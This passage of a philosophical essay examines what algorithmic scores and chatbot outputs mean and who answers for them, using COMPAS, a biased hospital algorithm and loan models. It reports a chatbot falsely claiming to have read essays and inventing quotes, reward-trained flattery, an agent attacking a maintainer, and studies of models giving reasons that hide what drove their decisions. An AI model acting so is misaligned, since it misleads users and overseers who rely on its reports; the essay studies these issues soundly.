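Alfred's view works best where people can recognise a good result without first interpreting the output, as they can with moles. Sentencing is harder, because while Loomis was in prison, nobody could find out whether he would have committed a crime if he had been free. A researcher could follow thousands of released prisoners instead, but she would have to choose whether to count crimes, arrests or convictions, and that choice would come close to deciding what "high risk" means. Alfred could pick whichever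 measure was most useful. But Loomis had not complained that COMPAS gave bad results on the whole. He wanted to be able to show that it was wrong about him, and if Alfred is right, his score was neither accurate nor inaccurate. Alfred may accept this, but courts could hardly say it to defendants.

### Meaning from outside the machine

Cappelen and Dever's own theory begins with *externalism*, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the person who uses the word or has the thought. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1975 with an imaginary planet that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound other than H₂O. A woman on Earth who knows no chemistry has a double there with exactly similar thoughts running through her head. Yet the woman's word "water" is about H₂O and her double's is about the other liquid, because those are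 the liquids each has dealt with.

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone introduces a name for a thing, and other people learn it from her and pass it on. A person at the end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman was some physicist or other. His use of the name refers to Feynman because of the chain, even though nothing in his head distinguishes Feynman from other physicists.

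An externalist theory makes a neural network easier to interpret, because much of the evidence for what its output means is in places that people can examine, such as the training cases, their labels and the corrections the network received. If the meaning of Lucie's score had to be somewhere among SmartCredit's weights, the bank could not claim to know it, because even the bank could not tell her what a single unit in the middle of the network meant.

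But philosophers developed these theories for humans. As Stone and Stojnić point out, Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. SmartCredit presumably intends nothing. Cappelen and Dever ask what the intention contributes and whether something else could contribute it, rather than inferring that SmartCredit's outputs are meaningless. An intention connects later uses of a word to earlier ones, and training similarly connects the network's outputs to earlier human judgments. Cappelen and Dever remove from the theory whatever is specific to humans and keep the more general pattern.

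It is hard to know when to stop removing things. If any causal connection were enough for meaning, tree rings would mean that there had been a drought, and almost everything would have a meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest preferring the theory on which people who interpret the system come to know the most. If judges take a high COMPAS score to predict crime, they may form false beliefs wherever police arrest people in one district for things they ignore in another. If they take it to predict arrest, they will know less about crime, but more of what they believe will be true. The standard might therefore favour a meaning that the company's label obscures. It also makes the meaning of an output depend partly on its interpreters, which some philosophers will think is backwards.

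### How "high risk" gets its meaning

Suppose SmartCredit prints "high risk" instead of a number. Human assessors had long used that phrase for applicants who were unlikely to repay, and SmartCredit learned from labels that recorded their judgments about particular people. On Cappelen and Dever's account, this history makes the output about the same property the assessors were talking about. In much the same way, a child's word "dog" comes to be about dogs because she learns it from adults who use it for dogs.

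The account allows for mistakes, as a theory of meaning must. If SmartCredit rates a reliable applicant as high risk, its output is false, even if the network did exactly what its training led it to do. The account also helps answer a question the bank overlooked, which is whether the score describes Lucie or predicts the grade an assessor would have given her. The assessors were trying to describe applicants, not to forecast their own opinions. If the network's output inherits the meaning of their grades, it describes Lucie too, and where the assessors were prejudiced, the network repeats their errors about applicants.

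The relabelled mole detector is a hard case for the theory because its output has two histories. The network wasn't trained on murders, so its history doesn't connect the output with murder. But the English word "murder" on the screen has its own history, which runs through the programmer who typed it. The theory needs a reason why the network's history should take precedence. With "high risk", the two histories usually give the same meaning, so nobody notices the problem. They may have given different meanings for COMPAS, if its developers took the phrase from talk about dangerous people and the statistics from police records.

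Externalists also face a well-known objection from accidental copies. If a power surge scrambled a computer's memory and by chance left SmartCredit's exact weights there, the resulting network would give every applicant the same score as the original. But it would have no history, so its scores would apparently mean nothing. Many externalists accept this result. It doesn't threaten the theory's use in practice, because engineers make copies deliberately and a copied file keeps its connection with the original training.

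### From a label to a claim

The name "Loomis" and the phrase "high risk" can appear on the same page without forming a claim about Loomis, just as "snow" and "green" both appear in a dictionary without forming the claim that snow is green. Someone or something has to apply the phrase to the man, which philosophers call *predication*. Some philosophers treat predication as an act of the mind, so in their view COMPAS could not do it.

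Cappelen and Dever explain it by function instead, drawing on work by Ruth Millikan and others. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Training selects among a network's states in a roughly similar way, keeping changes that make the network respond to an applicant's data with "high risk" when that applicant belongs in the group. The output's function is therefore to classify the applicant, which could count as predication even if no mind is involved.

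Predication is not enough to make a claim. A novelist who writes that it is raining does not commit himself to its being true. Cappelen and Dever again appeal to function to explain the difference. A score produced for a bank to rely on in lending has a different function from the same score produced in a test with an invented applicant, and only the first involves a commitment to its truth.

But the function of a score can be unclear. The Wisconsin court noted that COMPAS's makers had designed it to help prison and probation staff choose treatment and supervision, not for sentencing. If that design determined the score's function, the score in Loomis's report may not have committed anyone to the claim that he should be in prison for longer, or even that he was dangerous in the sense the judge had in mind. If the function instead depended on how courts used the score, the judges had changed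 it, even though the program stayed the same.

Even if the score involved a commitment, it may not have been an assertion. Philosophers disagree about what an assertion is, and the main theories give different results for the COMPAS score.

| What it is to assert something | Did COMPAS assert that Loomis was high risk? |
|---|---|
| To express a belief | Only if COMPAS has beliefs |
| To propose that the people in a conversation take something as given | Perhaps, since people in court took the score as given |
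| To make a move under a rule, such as "assert only what you know" | Only if the rule can apply to something that doesn't know it exists |
| To take on a duty to defend a claim or withdraw it | No, though the company could take on that duty |

In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn propose that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think a language model trained to be accurate may meet the first requirement but fails the second. COMPAS would also fail the second, although a company that deploys either system might be asserting something through it.

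### The octopus

The theory so far assumes that the outputs have meaning to explain. Nikhil Mahant's review of Cappelen and Dever's book identifies the book's essential premise as the claim that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human words. Critics can accept that claim and still deny that the outputs have those contents.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting B's replies that it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. A notices nothing during small talk. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how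 to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus knows nothing about bears or sticks and cannot help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their thought experiment, an octopus listens in on people's messages but gets only the language, so it cannot learn that relation however long it listens. They conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bender and other colleagues added in 2021 that readers supply the meaning themselves, because they can't help reading fluent text as someone's message. If the writer has no meaning to convey, they wrote, a reader's sense of understanding the text is "an illusion".

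An externalist can reply that the octopus got the word "coconut" from people who had handled coconuts. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. By the same reasoning, the octopus's messages might be about coconuts and bears. This reply works for reference, but it doesn't address most people's worry, which is that the octopus can't help A in an emergency.

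The bear has also become a weaker example. Bender and Koller tried a similar question on a language model of the time and got nonsense, but a current chatbot will give sensible advice because people have written a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that good advice never shows that a system has grasped meaning, but then their argument depends on their definition and not on anything the octopus fails to do. Their conclusion also covers only systems that learn from text alone, and they accepted that other kinds of data could make a difference. Many chatbots now also train on images, or on tasks in which a computer checks whether their code runs.

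### When the output is a sentence

The proposal that the programmers are speaking is much less plausible for a chatbot than for COMPAS, because people chose the labels that COMPAS prints, while nobody chose the sentences that a chatbot writes. As Stone and Stojnić put it, engineers design the chatbot but do not transparently design the form and content of its output.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, conclude that the chatbot speaks for itself. They think philosophers should start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it, rather than from the details of how it works or a theory of the mind. They then add plausible links between mental capacities. Someone who answers a question knows something, someone who knows something believes it, and someone who acts has intentions. A few such links lead from an ordinary remark about a chatbot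 to the conclusion that it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and the argument does not appeal to consciousness.

Cappelen and Dever spend much of the introduction on objections they consider bad. Critics often say that a language model is just autocomplete, meaning it only predicts the next word. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton, but nobody infers that it is *just* linen and cotton and has no value. Other critics point to the absurd mistakes that chatbots make. Cappelen and Dever respond that children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

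These replies succeed against the objections, but they do not show that the original observation is literally true. People also say that a blood test "found" an infection or that a search engine "found" a hotel, without concluding that either knows anything. If ChatGPT "answered" only in the sense that its text was an answer to the question, we can't infer that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they describe chatbots this way. They may be right about what most users mean, but users can mean something literally and be mistaken.

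*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a more cautious position. It considers two ways of debunking claims that chatbots have minds. One is to show that their impressive behaviour breaks down when the task changes, and the other is to explain that behaviour by causes that involve no mind. The paper finds neither decisive. It argues that ordinary talk gives some reason to credit chatbots with beliefs and desires, provided that having these requires fairly little, but it is much more cautious about crediting them with consciousness. This position is easier to accept than the whole hog view, although it depends heavily on how little a belief can require.

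### Meaning without a speaker

Stone and Stojnić sort the positions by listing three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
- An output is meaningful only if whatever produced it intended to communicate something.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Bender and her colleagues give up the claim that the outputs are meaningful, and Cappelen and Dever give up the claim that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić keep both claims and reject the link between meaning and intention.

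One argument against chatbots having intentions is based on how engineers train them. People rate possible replies, a scoring model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce text that scores well. This process doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will favour text that conveys any particular claim. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" to a user who hopes that P is true and "Yes, it's Q" to one who hopes for Q. If it consistently aims at anything, it aims at agreement. The argument is weaker for systems whose training also rewards correct answers in mathematics or programming, since those rewards push them at least somewhat towards truth.

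Their more important argument is about humans. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by accident. He did not intend to use that word, but it still has its usual meaning, and he loses the point. Or suppose a doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message he meant to send to his child. The nurse tests a patient and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The doctor would struggle to argue that the message was meaningless.

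Stone and Stojnić think that which word a speaker has used depends on the mental process that selected it from the speaker's vocabulary, and on the history that connects it with earlier uses, rather than on the speaker's intentions. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment and one for noise, and a speaker has used whichever one this process selected. They think language models have something similar. During training, a model's internal representation of "racket" shifts one way when the nearby words are "tennis" and "serve", and another way when they are "awful" and "banging". The trained model then uses these separate patterns to produce text. The marks that a wave leaves on a beach may happen to spell "racket", but they are not a word because no such process produced them.

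On this view, an English word produced by a chatbot has its ordinary meaning. The chatbot has to conform to the conventions of English, but it doesn't have to take part in them. People treat a chess program's output as chess moves for the same reason, although the program never agreed to the rules.

Chatbots also make up names, which is harder to explain by the history of words. In 2024 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald considered whether a language model is like a library, whose books have the meanings their authors gave them. If it were, the people who wrote a chatbot's training text would be speaking through it. But when someone asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him, it invented "Marion Starlight", a leader of the French Revolution whose life was plainly Robespierre's. No author had used that name for Robespierre, so Lederman and Mahowald inferred that if it referred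 to him, GPT-4 must have intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a human friend who plays the same game and means to describe a different revolutionary, but gets the facts so wrong that the description fits Robespierre. They think the friend's text is also about Robespierre, despite the friend's intention. Not everyone will share that intuition, because one could also say the friend described someone else incorrectly.

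### The word "I"

Critics of chatbots need to assume that chatbots produce meaningful text as much as enthusiasts do. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays that it had not opened. When she became suspicious, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines that she had never written. She complained that these statements were false, which they could be only if they had meaning.

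That reply also raises the question of who is speaking, because it contains the word "I", which normally refers to the speaker. If nobody was speaking, it is unclear what "I" referred to, and therefore why the sentence was false. Stone and Stojnić do not want to say that the chatbot itself asserted anything, so they need a way for "I" to refer to ChatGPT without making it a speaker in the full sense.

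Ordinary recordings and form letters suggest that such a way exists. The "I" in "I can't come to the phone" on an answering machine refers to the owner, who may be asleep when the message plays. In a form letter that begins "I am writing to inform you", it refers to the manager whose name is at the bottom. So "I" doesn't always refer to whatever played or printed the words. People work out whom it refers to from the way the message is used, and Guinzburg naturally took it to refer to the system that was supposed to be reading her essays. On that reading, ChatGPT's sentence was about ChatGPT and was false, whether or not anyone asserted it.

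When a chatbot on a company's website says "I", the word might refer to the company. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case treated the chatbot's words about refunds as the airline's own, although nobody at the airline had written or approved them. The ruling was about liability and did not depend on any theory of language. It is still a reasonable model for how an organisation can speak through a chatbot, because the airline had put the chatbot there to answer customers.

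Loomis's file could therefore have contained a false claim even if COMPAS had no mind and its programmers had never thought of him. The claim's content would come from the words and the history of the score, and who made the claim would be a separate question.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes over chatbots to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are. This is probably why better chatbots have not ended the disputes. Someone who thinks meaning requires an intention to communicate will look for that intention, while someone who thinks it requires a history will look at the training data, so both can watch the same conversation and keep their views.

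### Meanings that people have no words for

At the end of *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever speculate that AI systems may have *alien* contents, which human concepts cannot capture. SmartCredit might have such contents if it had learned to sort applicants by some complicated property of their spending and friendships that predicts default very well, but that no lender has noticed and no language has a word for.

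If the assessors' labels determine what the output means, then "high risk" still means high risk, and the strange property is only how the network detects it, as a doctor detects an infection by a fever. If the meaning depends on what training selected the output to track, the strange property might be the meaning, and "high risk" would be a poor translation of it. Cappelen and Dever's 2021 theory doesn't obviously rule out either reading, because it uses the history of labels to explain what the predicate means and function to explain how the predicate is applied to someone.

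Engineers could narrow the choice between the two readings by finding applicants who have the property but repay their loans. If training repeatedly corrected the network for calling such people high risk, that would support the ordinary meaning. If training included no such people, both readings would remain possible, and a bank that told an applicant she was high risk would be choosing one of them for her.

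## Does accountability depend on knowing what the output means?

If a bank prints "high risk" on a refusal letter when SmartCredit's output could still be read in two ways, it may not know what it has told the applicant. It can still sign the letter, hear her appeal and pay her compensation. So either the bank can be accountable without knowing what the output means, or these steps fall short of accountability.

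### Understanding a decision and answering for it

This table shows that people sometimes answer for decisions whose workings they don't understand (bottom left), and sometimes understand a decision's workings without having to answer for it (top right).

| | Someone answers for the decision | No one answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow how the system reached it | Robodebt's debts, after the 2021 settlement | Robodebt's debts, while the scheme ran |
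| No one can follow how the system reached it | Air Canada's refusal to honour its chatbot's promise | The refusal of Lucie's mortgage |

Robodebt divided annual income by 26, a rule any official who looked could follow, yet for years no one answered for the debts. The state began to answer for them once people took it to court, although the rule was no clearer then than it had been in 2015. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay Jake Moffatt even though the tribunal had no information about how the airline's chatbot produced its answer.

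People also answer for choices that nobody can trace through their brains. Cappelen and Dever point out that the human mind is a black box in the same sense as SmartCredit, because anyone who looked inside a skull would find only brain tissue. But a loan officer who refuses an application can give her manager reasons, the manager can question her about them, and she may decide differently next time. Nobody can question SmartCredit in this way, so the comparison supports making the bank answer for SmartCredit's decisions but gives little support for treating the network like an employee.

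The Air Canada case also depended on knowing what the output meant, which the table leaves out. Nobody could say how the chatbot reached its answer, but everyone knew what the answer meant because it was in plain English, so Moffatt could show it was false. If the chatbot had shown him only the number 7.3, he would have had nothing to hold the airline to. With Robodebt, people could follow the arithmetic, but the government called the result a debt when it often wasn't one. It is much easier to hold someone to account without knowing how a result was calculated than without knowing what it means.

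### A measure of need that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products. They had records from a large academic hospital for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. They could also see the software's inputs and what its developers had trained it to predict, which companies usually keep secret.

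The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

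The program did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because the developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did that about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. A program that predicts spending correctly will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

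Whether the program made a mistake depends on what its score meant. The score accurately forecast spending, and an auditor who tested only its forecasts would have approved the program. But it was wrong as a measure of need for thousands of people, and some of them lost help because of it.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three programs of their own in the same way, each to predict something different, to see how much the target mattered. They compared the patients in the top 3 per cent of each program's scores.

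| What the program predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients among those with the highest scores was nearly twice as high with one of the three programs as with another. A buyer looking at overall accuracy might still have thought the choice unimportant, because all three were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones.

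Doctors did little to correct the original program. They saw information about every patient who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend any of them. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients at each score whom the researchers' own program predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9 per cent.

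### Who had to answer for the mismatch

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers did this work without pay, and the company co-operated voluntarily.

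The heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive about the program, called Impact Pro, on 25 October 2019, according to Government Technology. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that they told the company the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not". They demanded that the company either show that the program did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

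The regulators required the company to answer regardless of who had chosen the target or why. But they could write the letter only because someone had found out what the score measured. Until then, a Black patient who did not get a place had no reason to suspect the program, and a hospital that looked into her complaint would have found an accurate forecast that did not take her race into account.

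It is harder to say who is to blame. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the developers' choice to predict costs reasonable, since the extra care was partly meant to save money and the whole industry did the same. But an industry-wide habit is a weak excuse when a simple comparison would have exposed the problem. The health systems had the medical records needed for that comparison, and they were the ones who treated high scores as a sign of need. The doctors have the best excuse, because nobody could notice a pattern like this from one practice's patients.

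### Does the score measure what people think it measures?

Social scientists call this question *construct validity*. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as need, intelligence or creditworthiness. Measuring one requires an observable substitute, and the measure is valid to the extent that the substitute behaves like the construct. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many of the harms people attribute to algorithms come from mismatches between a construct and its substitute.

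Checking validity takes more than one test. An investigator can ask whether a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, whether it also measures something it shouldn't, and what happens to people when an institution relies on it. Impact Pro's score would have passed a crude version of the first check, since sick people do generally cost more. It failed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, because it also reflected how easily people got treatment.

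Lucie's bank would find such checks harder, because it could compare SmartCredit's scores with repayment only for people who had received loans. If SmartCredit wrongly marks down everyone who follows fans of French film, those people never get loans, and the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of these loans, and it should count those losses as part of the cost of knowing what its scores mean.

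Construct validity is a more modest question than the one philosophers of language argue about, which is how a number can be about anything. A statistician can show that a score is a bad measure of need without answering that question, but she has to start from someone's claim about what the score is for. It isn't a flaw in a bathroom scale that it can't measure intelligence, because nobody claims it does.

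### Different mistakes and different people at fault

When a patient misses out on extra care because of her score, the result is the same for her whatever went wrong, but who is to blame depends on how the score relates to its meaning.

Suppose the manufacturer's manual said clearly that the score predicted spending, and a hospital used it to rank patients by need. The score would be correct, and the hospital would have misread it. If the manufacturer had instead sold the same score as a measure of need, it would have mislabelled it, and a hospital that trusted the label would have some excuse. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the program's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, so the real case looks more like mislabelling, although a large hospital could have checked.

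A score may also mean nothing. A company might sell hospitals a program whose numbers have no stable connection with spending, illness or anything else. Such a score has no correct reading, so nobody could misread it and a better label wouldn't help. The main fault would lie with the hospital managers who relied on it without testing it, and with the seller if he knew it was meaningless. The remedies also differ. Staff who misread a score need training, a mislabelled score needs a new label or a new target, and a hospital should stop using a meaningless one.

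A regulator can avoid sorting this out by making one party responsible for all of it. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes a memo in which the state's financial regulator told insurers that they would be responsible if outside tools led to biased underwriting or pricing, and that they must not use such tools unless a thorough assessment had shown that the tools did not discriminate unfairly. A customer would not have to find out whether the insurer had misread a score or the supplier had mislabelled it. The insurer would still want to know, because it might have a claim against the supplier. Insurers must also investigate before anyone complains, so holding them accountable leads them to learn some of what they might seem to need to know before they can be held accountable.

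### The speaker need not be the one who answers

The statement that Eric Loomis was high risk could be attributed to the judge, the programmers, COMPAS itself or nobody. None of these attributions settles who must answer for the statement, though people would naturally expect the speaker to.

Someone may have to answer for an output even if nobody was speaking through it. A smoke alarm makes no claims, but a landlord who fits a faulty one can't defend himself by saying so. If the judge was the speaker, he does have to answer for the sentence, since Loomis could appeal against it. But people often speak for an organisation without having much to answer for. Amber Lynch told patients' families about naviHealth's decisions and called herself a messenger, which was largely true because managers had set the targets. If the programmers were the speakers, the company would still be answerable for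 their work, even if they had left years before Loomis's arrest.

Speaking and answering for what is said are most clearly separate roles if the machine itself can be the speaker. When an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, the agent was the only actor anybody could identify, and no one answered for what it wrote.

Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation from the philosopher John Searle. Being accountable is a status, like being a company director. An institution has to appoint a director under its rules, and it appoints people it expects to be able to do the job. Expertise in business doesn't make someone a director without that appointment. Producing a meaningful sentence requires no appointment, so proving that chatbots mean every word they produce would not make them any more accountable.

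Meaning may also depend on accountability in one respect. One theory holds that to assert something is to take on a duty to defend or withdraw it, so an output can't be an assertion unless somebody is answerable for it. If nobody were, "high risk" could still be about Loomis and could still be false, but nobody would have vouched for it. If that theory is right, a company that wants people to rely on its system's outputs as assertions has to accept responsibility for them. Software firms that advertise their products' answers and disclaim them in the small print are trying to get that reliance without accepting the responsibility.

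### When a model gives its own reasons

SmartCredit produces only a number. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. If the bank replaced SmartCredit with one of these models, Lucie could receive several paragraphs of reasoning with her refusal. She would then have reasons to dispute, provided they were the ones that led to the refusal.

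*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for reasoning to be faithful in this sense. The reasoning has to be enough to determine the answer, it has to include everything in the request that affected the answer, and changing it would have to change the answer. Reasoning that fails the last condition may be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

The evidence on whether models meet these conditions is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews 2023 and 2025 experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into a question, and models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. The paper also cites two 2025 works which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and a 2026 finding that models may keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports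 earlier evidence that faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model. These findings are discouraging for Lucie, because a model can probably say yes or no to a loan without working through any steps, whereas it may be unable to solve a hard mathematics problem that way.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions much like hers. They had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. For each factor, they made two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor. They checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning cited the factor as a justification. They counted a factor as unstated if it had a statistically significant effect but appeared as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

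Every model tested had such factors in at least one of three tasks, which also included hiring and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, approved applicants 4.8 points more often if they seemed proficient in English and 4.4 points more often if they wrote formally. Five of the seven models favoured women by up to about three points.

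These effects are small. Another language model wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than the intended factor. Arcuschin and colleagues removed 42 per cent of the candidate factors because of problems like this, but some flawed ones may remain. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Training models to reason may not solve the problem, however. The researchers found the same number of unstated factors in loan decisions by a reasoning model as in those by a related model without such training.

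Mentioning a factor doesn't guarantee an accurate account of its effect either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender far more than the other models. In loan cases it sometimes called such details irrelevant, which the researchers counted as stating them. If a factor that the model calls irrelevant still affects the decision, the applicant is worse off than if the model had not mentioned it, because she has been falsely assured that it didn't matter. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found a similar conflict in immigration decisions. The models' interview answers were that gender should not matter, but their choices slightly favoured women.

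### What this does to an appeal

Suppose the reason given in the model's output for refusing Lucie a loan is that her debts are too high for her income, when a more formal letter would have got her the loan. She spends a year paying off her credit card, applies again in the same chatty style, and is refused again. Or she appeals, and a conscientious reviewer checks the figures, finds that her debts are rather high, and upholds the decision. The stated reason is accurate and relevant, so the reviewer has no cause to look further.

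Lucie can't discover this from her own case. Arcuschin and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of pairs to detect each effect, and a difference of 3.7 points means most applicants would have received the same decision either way. But someone with access to the model could test her refusal. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. If the bank lowered Lucie's debts in a copy of her application and the model still refused her, she would have good evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. The test is less useful for finding reasons that the model left out. The loan might depend on both her debts and her style, and the bank would detect only the factor it thought to change.

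An unfaithful reason can still be useful if the bank adopts it as its own. Loan officers are probably sometimes wrong about why they made a decision too, but a lender that gives a reason commits itself to a standard. If the bank tells Lucie that her debts are too high, it can't easily explain why it lent to someone with the same debts and income and an otherwise similar file. A regulator who could see both files could hold the bank to its stated reason even if that reason hadn't influenced the model. This would do more to make the bank consistent than to help Lucie with her next application, since she still wouldn't know what to change.

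### Must meaning come first?

Knowing what the output means must come first, the argument goes, because answering for a decision includes justifying it. The bank can apologise to Lucie or compensate her without knowing what "550" means. But to justify the refusal, it has to show that something about her counted against lending to her. The score shows this only if it is about her prospects of repaying, or something that bears on them. A bank that doesn't know what the score is about therefore can't know whether it has a justification. Cappelen and Dever similarly ask whether legal software that displays "guilty" is really tracking guilt. A court that couldn't answer shouldn't rely on the software, however many officials had signed the verdict.

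Impact Pro strengthens this argument because its problem went unnoticed even though the company was easy to identify, the forecasts were accurate, the program ignored race, and doctors reviewed many of the patients. Anyone who had demanded an account of the program before 2019 would probably have received a sincere and reassuring one.

The opposing argument is that investigators can often establish who did what without interpreting the system's outputs. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to do this when groups of AI systems and robots cause an accident. Every participant, human or machine, signs each message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can secretly alter. After an accident, investigators rerun the events with some messages removed and see whether the accident still happens. They then give each participant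 a degree of responsibility, ρ:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages they have to change together to prevent the accident, and |W| is the number of other messages they have to hold fixed for the change to work. If several combinations would prevent the accident, a participant's degree is the highest that results from any of them.

Suppose two planning programs each order a robot arm to swing, either order is enough to move it, and the arm hits a worker. Removing only one order wouldn't have stopped the arm, so X contains both orders, W is empty, and each planner gets a degree of ½. If the arm needed both orders to move, removing either one would have stopped it, so each planner gets a degree of 1. The degrees can therefore add up to more than one, unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem. Du and Chen treat a participant as culpable only if it also broke a duty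 that someone had registered in advance.

They describe the method as auditing "the event, not the model". Its practical limits are that an exact rerun requires software that behaves identically each time, and that the record misses anything participants communicate outside it. The more important limit here is that someone has to specify the bad outcome before the analysis can start. This is easy when a robot has broken a worker's arm. To use the method for Lucie, an investigator would have to specify that the bank had *wrongly* refused her, which requires deciding what the score ought to have measured.

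Impact Pro offers better support for the view that accountability need not wait until we know what the output means. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem, measured it and helped to reduce it without settling what the score meant. One philosopher might say it meant future cost, because the developers had trained it on costs, and another that it meant need, because hospitals used it that way. They could still agree about which patients had lost places and how to change the program. On the first view the hospitals misread a correct score, and on the second the score itself was wrong, but the philosophers could settle who was to blame by reading what the company told its customers, without a theory of reference.

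Investigators needed to know what the score predicted and what people had claimed it measured. Accountability for a score depends on these facts, which are about meaning in the everyday sense. It does not seem to depend on knowing what makes a score mean one thing rather than another, as long as investigators can compare the score with something outside it, such as blood pressure or repaid loans.

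Loomis's case is harder because no one could make that comparison while he was in prison. If "high risk" meant that he himself was dangerous, he could dispute the claim, although neither side could prove its case. If it meant only that people with similar records often reoffend, it might have been true even if he was harmless, and he should have argued instead that the judge had no right to sentence him based on other people's crimes.

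## How much accuracy is worth giving up for a decision people can understand?

Suppose Lucie's bank can choose between two programs. One wrongly refuses fewer people, but nobody can explain its decisions. The other makes more mistakes, but it shows each applicant which facts counted against her, so she can dispute them. This choice is a trade-off, one of the three things that weighing could mean. Some people would keep certain decisions for humans however accurate the programs were, but few of them mean decisions about mortgages.

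### The case for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should not give up accuracy for explanations. Critics of opaque software expect a doctor who relies on it to be able to justify its findings, as an engineer can explain why a bridge will hold. London replies that medicine seldom works this way, because doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. He takes the point from Aristotle, who noticed that people with long experience can get better results than people who know only the theory.

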